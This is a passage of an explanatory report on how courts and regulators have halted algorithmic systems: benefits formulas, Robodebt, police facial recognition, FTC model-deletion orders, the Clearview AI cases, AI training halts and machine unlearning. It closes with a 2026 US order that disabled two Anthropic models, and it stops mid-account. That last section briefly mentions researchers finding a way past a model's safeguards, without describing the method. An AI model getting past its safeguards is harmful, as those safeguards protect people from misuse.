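| First interim order | 3 February 2012, after 16 days | 7 February 2017, after 12 days |
| People it covered | 12 | 7 |
| Protection for everyone | 25 March 2014, after 797 days | 14 May 2018, after 473 days |
| Ruling on the merits | 28 March 2016, after 1,531 days | 14 May 2018, after 473 days |
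| Ground | Due process | Faulty rule-making |

The Arkansas claimants won a statewide ban sooner than the Idaho claimants, and that ban covered the algorithm itself. But an agency can fix a faulty notice by publishing a better one, and Arkansas did so within about a year. Idaho must produce a formula that is accurate enough and open to challenge before it can take the old budgets away.

### Robodebt in Australia

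No court issued an injunction against Robodebt, a much larger scheme that the Australian government piloted in 2015 and automated the following year. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, which the tax records did not show, so the agency divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. If that produced an apparent overpayment, people had to disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

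Suppose that someone is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight. Claimants may earn A$100 without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. (The real rules had more steps.)

- While unemployed, this person earns nothing and correctly receives 13 × A$550 = A$7,150.
- The yearly income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight.
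- On A$1,000, the benefit would fall by half of A$900, or A$450, leaving A$100.
- The agency therefore demands 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. People who need benefits for part of a year seldom have one.

Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal said the same in individual cases. Each decision bound the agency only in that case. The agency neither appealed nor changed its practice, so the question did not reach a court that could settle it for everyone.

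Victoria Legal Aid then looked for a test case. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019, and the benefits agency recalculated her debt to zero, which removed most of what the court had to decide. The second, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The agency had demanded about A$2,750 from her and taken her tax refund towards it. It largely dropped that debt too, but she continued her case, partly to recover interest on the money it had held.

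In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis. Eight days later the Federal Court, with both sides' agreement, declared Amato's debt invalid. Because the government ended the scheme before the court ruled, the halt was technically a voluntary withdrawal under pressure from a lawsuit. Only a claimant whose own dispute was unresolved could have obtained an injunction, and the agency often settled such disputes.

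In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million, an average of less than A$260 per person. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later revealed how much officials had known about the legal problem. The claimants reopened the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

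The Australian claimants received far more money back than those in Idaho and Arkansas, but the Australian scheme ran for more than four years. With an early interim order, many people would never have received the demands.

### Newer disputes

Australia has since had a smaller problem with automated penalties for jobseekers. Parliament changed the law in April 2022 to give officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments, but the automated system did not change. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that 964 people had lost payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024. Officials paused these cancellations without a court order.

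In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to stop the family benefits agency from using risk scores to choose whom to investigate. They argue that the scoring discriminates because a low income or a disability benefit can raise a person's score. Both the case and the scoring continued through 2025. Like the SyRI claimants, the organisations are challenging a system that selects people for checks but does not itself cut their payments, so it is harder for them to show immediate harm than it was for Jones.

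### How often lawsuits contribute

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Legal action contributed to a minority of the cancellations, and agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked were a more common reason. Other reasons included protests, critical press coverage, and concerns about bias or privacy. Several reasons often applied to the same system, so a lawsuit could contribute without being decisive.

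Litigation may partly explain those doubts. Idaho's department knew when it built its tool that many of the records were faulty, but only a later analysis, which experts reported in the lawsuit, showed why its software had rejected the last 265. The study also covers only systems that public bodies paused or cancelled, so it can't show how often systems keep running after people sue.

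## Court rulings and suspensions of facial recognition in public places

The benefit claimants in Idaho and Arkansas could show a judge how an algorithm had harmed them. But most people scanned by police facial recognition cameras lose nothing they would notice, and many never learn they were scanned. Courts in Britain, Argentina and Brazil have still ruled against such systems. The British and Brazilian systems were back in use within three years. The Argentine system has been off since 2022, and a court has now agreed to its return on condition that it can be audited.

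### How live facial recognition works

The police compile a watchlist of people they want to find, with a photograph of each. Software converts every photograph into a set of numbers describing the face. It does the same for each face that passes a camera in the street, compares the two sets and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system raises an alert. An officer looks at both images and decides whether colleagues nearby should stop the person. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The police can set the threshold in most systems, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the leading British judgment on the technology.

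On 21 December 2017, a typical day according to the judgment, South Wales Police parked a van with cameras on Queen Street in central Cardiff from 8 am to 4 pm. Their three watchlists had 919 entries: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The software raised ten alerts, two of which were wrong, and officers made two arrests.

### South Wales: unlawful, but with no order to stop

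Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was on Queen Street that day. In March 2018 he was near the cameras again, at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist either time. He sued with the support of Liberty, a human rights group, and lost in the High Court in September 2019. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on 11 August 2020, 964 days after the Queen Street deployment and more than three years after the force began its trial.

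His main argument rested on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as in the SyRI case. An interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", meaning that published rules must limit what officials can do. The Hague court had left this requirement undecided, but it was decisive in *Bridges* because the rules gave individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed it to list people "where intelligence is required", which could cover almost anyone.

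The judges did not object to the technology itself. The Court of Appeal's official summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), records that they found its use proportionate because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. They also accepted that a police force's own published policy can count as "law" for this purpose, so South Wales Police could fix the main defect by writing a better policy.

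The second defect, which required more work, was that the force had never checked its software for racial or sex bias. British public bodies have a duty to consider whether their policies might discriminate. One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and had seen no sign of bias. About 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people he classed as white northern Europeans. But that figure can't show whether the software was biased unless the ethnic makeup of the passers-by is also known. If everyone else made up 1.5% of passers-by, the software treated the two groups equally. If they made up only 0.5%, it wrongly flagged them three times as often.

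The force could not measure bias from its street deployments because it immediately deleted the data of everyone who had not triggered an alert. The judges considered this deletion a crucial protection for privacy. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software. The court found no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it found that the force had not done enough to check. It also held that the force's data protection assessment was deficient because the assessment assumed that Article 8 was not infringed.

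Both sides agreed that a declaration would be a sufficient remedy and argued only about its wording. The court adopted the wording proposed by the police, which declared the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful on the two days in question "and on an ongoing basis", but it did not order the force to stop. The lack of an order is less surprising given that both sides had treated the case as a way to get early guidance before other forces adopted the technology. South Wales Police did not appeal, and it paused its live deployments. The case did not cover the force's use of facial recognition to search its photograph collections for people in still images.

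Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition* reports that, after the judgment, the national code on surveillance cameras and South Wales Police's own policies incorporated parts of it, and the College of Policing, the professional body for officers, published guidance for all forces. It also reports that the force commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software for bias. Jacques (2022), in *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, reported that on 16 March 2022 the force announced new trial deployments in Cardiff.

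On 5 April 2023, 967 days after the judgment, the laboratory published its findings and the force announced that it would resume regular use. It was still using the technology in 2025, when it placed cameras around central Cardiff for rugby internationals.

At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women, and about one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed. At lower thresholds, black people received noticeably more false alerts. The chief constable concluded that his force's use of the technology did not discriminate. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, told ITV News in *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras after report finds* (2023) that the tests had confirmed the bias and shown only that the police could adjust their settings to reduce it. Both descriptions fit the results.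 The police choose the threshold, so the protection against bias lasts only as long as they keep it high enough.

### London: the written policy survives

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a new policy on live facial recognition on 11 September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged it. Seven months before the policy, officers had stopped Thompson, who is black, near London Bridge because the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

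The High Court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026. Its official summary, the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), explains that the policy contains what had been missing in South Wales. It sets criteria for the watchlists and allows cameras in only three situations:

- at crime hotspots and places linked to missing people;
- to protect major events and important infrastructure;
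- where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will appear.

A senior officer must authorize each deployment after considering its effect on people's rights, including whether it might discourage lawful protest.

Thompson and Carlo argued that these categories still let the police put cameras across much of London. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of the city the policy covered, because they thought the reports did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. The refusal seems too strict, since a rule that permits cameras almost everywhere does little to restrict where police put them. The court answered that a power can be broad without being arbitrary if clear criteria govern how officers use it. It also found that hotspots depend on crime data and intelligence, not on how many people pass, and that many busy places do not qualify.

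Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the ruling left significant questions unanswered because the claimants framed their case narrowly. They did not dispute that the policy was proportionate, and they did not invoke the equality duty, which had helped Bridges win. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the Met had done enough to check its software for bias, one of the points on which South Wales Police had lost in 2020. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown*, reported on the day of the judgment that the claimants planned to appeal.

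### Buenos Aires: a system that broke its own rules

The Argentine case concerned alleged breaches of existing rules as well as missing ones. When the city of Buenos Aires introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in 2019, a city resolution strictly limited the system's use and required officials to destroy a person's data once the court order against that person had ended. According to Amnesty International (2026), the city exceeded those limits.

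According to Abel's *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026), the system automatically took identity card numbers from the national list of wanted people, fetched the matching photographs from the national identity registry and loaded them into the city's cameras. If the list contained the wrong number, the police could arrest an innocent person even if the cameras recognized the face correctly. Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that 141 of the 1,648 people detained, about one in twelve, were not wanted.

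In 2020, two civil society groups, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA) and the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), challenged the system through an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. Judge Roberto Gallardo did not suspend the system until April 2022. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* traces his interim order to the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* instead emphasizes his finding that the system had given access to the biometric data of people nobody was looking for, including politicians, judges and journalists.

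According to Amnesty International, the case revealed that the city had made almost ten million requests for biometric data to the national registry, although the list of wanted people had no more than about 40,000 names. Repeated requests about the same people might explain part of this total, which amounts to some 250 requests per name. But a computer expert also found 15,459 people in the system's search engine who were not on the list, and whom the police therefore had no court order to look for.

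Gallardo's order lasted about three months. In July 2022 the city's highest court removed him from the case and upheld the city's challenge to the suspension, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). But on 7 September another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the way the city had introduced the system was unconstitutional. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* notes that she treated privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. That reasoning fit a remedy that stopped the system for everyone, unlike the early orders in Idaho and Arkansas, which protected only the people who had sued.

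An appeals court upheld her decision on 28 April 2023. It also barred the city from restarting the system until it met a list of requirements, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023). By then the system had not been used to look for fugitives for some time. Amnesty International dates its use to 2019 and 2020, so the rulings mostly prevented its return.

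The courts stopped the facial recognition system used to find fugitives but not the cameras, and the city later bought more cameras, drones and mobile units. The rulings also did not bind other governments. Brodersen (2025) reported in *Reconocimiento facial* that similar systems were advancing in several provinces while the capital's remained suspended.

The system was still suspended when Amnesty International wrote its report, published in August 2026. In October, Abel reported that a court had lifted the suspension on condition that the system can be audited. The parties were still discussing what kind of audit to do. The simplest would compare the system's inputs with its outputs to look for bias, while a more thorough one would test each component separately. The original supplier had told the court that it could not provide any information because it only held a licence for another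 company's software.

The city now wants a different supplier, reportedly Clearview AI, an American company that has also faced orders over its collection of photographs. The supplier could not use the city's footage to train its own AI, and judges would request each addition to the watchlist. This addresses the 15,459 unauthorized entries, but the audit still matters because judicial control of the list would not show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

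### São Paulo: an interim order that fell on appeal

In Brazil, public defenders and civil society groups sued the São Paulo metro in March 2022 over a new camera network capable of facial recognition. Later that month, a judge issued an interim order barring the capture and processing of passengers' facial data. The case rested largely on Brazil's data protection law and on how little the metro had disclosed about the risks to passengers and how their data would be protected.

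It was the fastest of the three orders, but the state's appeals court lifted it later in 2022, and the metro put the new cameras into service. The appeal concerned only the interim order, so it did not settle whether facial recognition in the metro was lawful.

### Who decides that the problem is fixed?

| | South Wales | Buenos Aires | São Paulo metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Private life, data protection and equality | Constitutional rights, breach of the system's own rules | Data protection |
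| Time to order | 964 days from the Queen Street deployment to the declaration | About three years from launch to the interim order | Weeks from the lawsuit |
| What stopped | One force's live facial recognition | The city's search for fugitives by camera | Facial recognition of passengers |
| What followed | Regular use resumed in April 2023 | Court allowed a return in 2026, subject to an audit | Appeals court lifted the order in 2022 |

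The British cases support the idea that when a court finds that a system lacks proper rules, officials write them and the system returns. Arkansas did the same with its care algorithm. The other two cases fit less well. São Paulo's system returned because the order was overturned on appeal, not because the metro had satisfied the judge. Buenos Aires already had rules and broke them, so writing new ones would not have been a convincing response.

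The length of each halt seems to depend on who checks that the problems have been fixed. South Wales Police commissioned its own tests and decided when to resume, whereas Buenos Aires needed a court's permission and has been waiting since 2022. An injunction in *Bridges* might also have prolonged the South Wales halt, because the force would have had to show a judge that it had fixed the problems.

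The police have reasonable arguments for continuing to use facial recognition. The Court of Appeal asked for clearer policies and a proper check for bias, and South Wales Police supplied both. One of the force's senior officers said that nothing in the judgment had "fundamentally undermined" facial recognition, according to ID Tech's *South Wales Police return with new facial recognition system following legal defeat*. The force says its earlier deployments led to 61 arrests, none of them wrongful. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports.

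Results vary widely. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras fixed to street furniture and the Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests, or one for roughly every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned about half a million faces in a trial costing more than £320,000 and received a single alert, which was false, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026). The two forces may not have used comparable watchlists or thresholds, and neither result shows how many of the same people the police would have found without the cameras.

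The deputy leader of the city of Buenos Aires said that facial recognition had caught more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1,648 detentions mentioned in the lawsuit, at least 141 of which involved people who were not wanted for anything.

Civil liberties groups object mainly to police forces writing their own rules. Big Brother Watch pointed out in 2023 that no British statute mentioned live facial recognition and that Parliament had never debated it. A force can rewrite its own policy, and a court will then consider only whether the new version is clear enough. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament legislates. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025,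 but forces have not waited for the outcome.

Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough in its first deployments of facial recognition (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). In August 2026, eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned introduction of the technology (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*). The Metropolitan Police planned to have permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, in December (local reports collected in Crow's Nest, 2026, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*).

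In November 2026 the Met began a trial in which 100 officers scan people's faces with handheld devices. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticized it for allowing scans without consent. The High Court's April ruling concerned only the policy on live cameras, so challenging the handheld scans will probably require a new case.

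## Orders to delete a model or stop its training

Most halts leave the model intact. The rulings on facial recognition stopped police from scanning people but did not affect the software that had learned to recognize faces, and OpenAI kept ChatGPT's model on its servers while the service was blocked in Italy. A company that closes a service can usually reopen it, license the model to someone else or build a new product on the model. Some regulators have therefore targeted the model itself or the data used to train it.

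Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the weights the main asset a developer gets for its money, and cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the training data, so an order to delete only the data leaves the company with most of what it gained from that data.

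### What the order has to specify

Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on ten million photographs, 50,000 of which it obtained unlawfully. It adapts the model for airports, trains a smaller model to imitate the original's answers, and gives a customer a copy. Whoever orders the model deleted has to specify which photographs were obtained unlawfully, which of these models count as derived from them, whether the customer's copy must also be deleted, and who will check compliance.

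The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has usually answered the second question very broadly. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the photo app developer Everalbum covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using the app users' biometric information. That wording would require deletion of the original model and the airport version. It would probably also cover the imitation, although the imitation never processed a photograph. Forcing the customer to delete its copy is harder, because an order normally binds only the company it names and those acting with it.

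### Three American deletion orders

The FTC first used model deletion as a remedy in November 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users. The company had already collapsed, so the order probably destroyed very little. Earlier that year the FTC had fined Google over children's data on YouTube and fined Facebook over broken privacy promises, but it let both companies keep the models they had trained. As Wilf-Townsend recounts, Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the fine on Google did nothing to reverse the value the data had added to YouTube's algorithm.

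| | Everalbum | WW/Kurbo | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Final on 6 May 2021 | Court approval on 3 March 2022 | Announced in December 2023 |
| Tainted data | Photos and face data from users of the Ever app | Data on under-13s collected without proper parental notice and consent | Images collected for facial recognition in shops |
| What else had to go | Models developed wholly or partly from the face data | Algorithms and other work derived from the data | Algorithms and other products developed from the images |
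| Other terms | Express consent before using face data | $1.5 million penalty and a limit on keeping children's data | Five-year ban on facial recognition for security or surveillance |

Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but according to the FTC it did so automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The order gave it 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete the models.

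Kurbo was a weight loss app for children, owned by the company formerly called Weight Watchers. Hundreds of users signed up as teenagers and later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13. The FTC says they kept access until its staff contacted the companies. Kurbo may have had no model for the order to destroy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data.

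The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further because it also banned a use of the technology, regardless of whose data it was built on. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used cameras to compare shoppers with tens of thousands of pictures, many of them blurry, of suspected troublemakers. The system produced thousands of false matches, and the FTC alleged that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify outside companies that had received them and tell those companies to delete them too, according to HIPAA Journal. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

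None of these orders was an emergency measure. Supermarket News reports that Rite Aid denied the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. Everalbum had closed the Ever app about seven months before its order became final.

### What is known about compliance

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Everalbum order required statements sworn under penalty of perjury and let the FTC inspect records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. It did not require anyone independent to examine the models. The FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report at the request of a campaign group, as the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes.

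Everalbum, by then called Paravision, filed that report in 2022 and said it had met the deadline for deleting everything required. It also said it had never used photographs from Ever to train the face recognition technology it was selling, and had instead used public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area.

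This is hard to reconcile with the FTC's complaint, which alleged that the company had used Ever photographs to develop the technology it sold to businesses. The most likely explanation is that Paravision had replaced the older models by 2022. If so, the remedy worked roughly as intended, and Paravision withstood it, since it was still advertising one of the highest-ranked face recognition systems in the world. But the public can't tell whether the new models drew on the old ones. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), in *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data*, had already questioned whether the order covered models built from other data.

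Much less is public about the other two companies. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, when more than half of its ban remained.

### A remedy out of favour

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in principle but criticizes what he calls the FTC's "no bad bytes" rule. Under that rule, the model in the face recognition example above would have to be deleted because of half of one per cent of the photographs, even if removing them would not have changed how well it worked. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt and whether a narrower remedy would do. No court had ruled on any of this when he wrote, because the companies had settled.

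His criticism applies more strongly to a general model with millions of users than to a photo app. The rule's severity may also make it less useful, since a regulator will hesitate to destroy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars over a small part of its data.

The FTC does not seem to have ordered a company to delete a model since its leadership changed in January 2025, though it has sometimes required data deletion. A 2025 settlement required the toy maker Apitor to delete data collected through its Android app unless parents had been properly notified and had consented, according to Perkins Coie. But a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required no deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures",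 although all options remain available. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the FTC also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation.

On the day Meador spoke, 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given an outside company nearly three million users' photographs. The settlement barred OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but did not require any deletion.

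The recipient, a facial recognition company called Clarifai, deleted its models anyway. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs, and on 16 April told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on them. The withdrawal was voluntary but late, since Clarifai had received the photographs in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the company did not disclose how long the models had been in use. Models derived from the photographs may survive elsewhere.

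### Clearview AI and the limits of jurisdiction

The FTC had the advantage of dealing with companies that were in the United States and had agreed to its terms. European regulators have been dealing with Clearview AI, an American company that has not agreed to theirs. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the web so that police and other customers could search them by face.

| Authority | Decision | Fine |
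|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying |

The Italian, British, Greek and French authorities also ordered Clearview to delete data about people in their countries. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR. It did not contest the Dutch fine through the normal procedure, and the Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, because the fines and bans had not changed the company's behaviour.

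Clearview did fight in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had also banned it from adding more British residents' data, according to Pinsent Masons. A tribunal sided with the company in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. The ICO appealed and won on three of four grounds in October 2025.

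That ruling confirmed that the ICO had jurisdiction. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the deletion order should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). On 19 December 2025 Clearview got permission to challenge the jurisdiction ruling in the Court of Appeal, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the ICO's order, the courts had not yet considered whether Clearview must delete anything.

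The deletion itself would be fairly simple. Clearview's software searches a database of stored faces, so once the company removes a person's entries, the software can no longer find that person, even if the model that compares faces stays the same. Identifying whose entries to remove is harder, since photographs rarely show which country a person lives in. Clearview raised this objection to a similar order in British Columbia, but a judge upheld the order in December 2024. The company had already agreed, in an Illinois lawsuit, to filter out photographs linked to that state.

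### Stopping Grok's training in Ireland

On 7 May 2024, X began training Grok on European users' public posts, but it did not offer an opt-out setting until mid-July. In early August, the Irish data protection authority, which is X's lead regulator under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, went to the High Court. This was the first time it had used its power to seek urgent orders.

On 8 August, 93 days after the training began, X promised the court to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the case ended. The court never had to issue an order, but the promise had much the same force because breaking an undertaking to a court can be contempt.

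The undertaking did not require X to delete or retrain a model. xAI released Grok-2 five days after the undertaking, and if European posts had already influenced its weights, that influence remained. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on the posts had been lawful.

The authority had meanwhile asked the European Data Protection Board for its general view on such models. In December 2024 the Board said that regulators could respond to unlawful training by ordering a company to erase the data or, if proportionate, the model itself. European regulators therefore have a deletion power comparable to the FTC's, although no authority is publicly known to have used it on a large language model.

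### Stopping Meta's training in Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority acted much more quickly, six days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect on 26 June 2024. The policy let Meta train AI on public posts. On 2 July, the authority ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train AI across all its products, including data about people without accounts. It doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis, and objected that the company informed users poorly, made it hard to opt out and used children's data.

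Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply, a trivial amount for a company of its size, but it did not ignore the order. It asked the authority to reconsider, and on 10 July the authority granted it only more time to prove that it had complied. Meta then withdrew its generative AI features in Brazil, which the order had not required. The authority may have had more leverage because Meta had a large business in Brazil, whereas Clearview did not have one in Europe.

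The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days. In return, Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify its objection form, and open the form to non-users. It also agreed not to train on the data of under-18s until the authority had finished its investigation. Meta could then train on the posts of adults who did not object.

The Brazilian order also did not affect existing models. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 model on 23 July, during the suspension. Even if the model had been trained on Brazilians' posts, the authority had no control over the downloaded copies, as with DeepSeek's R1.

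A regulator or claimant would do better to act before training starts, but a court may not be persuaded that early. Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025, using European users' public posts. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May, after a preliminary review, because it thought Meta could rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis.

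### Why a model can't simply forget

Deleting a whole model is much easier than removing one person's data from it. Each training example slightly changes a great many weights, and later examples build on those changes, so no particular weight holds one person's photo or post. The model can still retain some examples almost word for word, and users can sometimes get it to reproduce them.

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Exact unlearning must produce a model that could equally well have come from training without that data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch, which requires the computation of a full training run.

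An exact method that takes less computation splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If one person asks for deletion and all their data is in one part, the developer retrains only one of the ten models. But if ten such people are spread at random across the parts, the developer must retrain an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5 models. With 50 people, it is nearly all ten. Developers also normally train a large language model on all its data together, because each separate model would have less data to train on.

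Approximate unlearning trains the finished model further to suppress what it learned from the unwanted data. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but it may only hide the knowledge. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general performance. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers compressed them by storing their weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed models would have greatly underestimated how much they retained.

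*Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, treats unlearning as an emerging way to reconcile generative AI with privacy law, but companies handling individual requests mostly don't attempt it. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that they delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, while existing models keep what they have learned. Kota defends this as the most honest answer the technology allows. It is more honest than promising that a model retains nothing about someone, but that person has to wait until the company retires the model.

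Deleting data can be difficult even in ordinary databases. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts 205 violations of the GDPR's right to erasure that regulators found in the law's first five years, or one every nine days.

Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different sets of training data can lead to the same weights, so an inspector can't prove from the weights alone that a developer has removed a particular record's influence. The inspector needs evidence of how the developer trained the model, such as logs and a list of the data used, and a way to check that this evidence is genuine. The Everalbum order required the company to keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance, but it did not mention training logs.

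## The US order that took Anthropic's strongest models offline in June 2026

In a letter on 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. This was much faster than a deletion order, which takes months to negotiate and is hard to check. Lutnick withdrew the restriction 18 days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

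### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

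Before the order, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported finding a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury secretary and other officials. A discussion on ChinaTalk dates a call to Thursday 11 June. According to David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Amodei declined.

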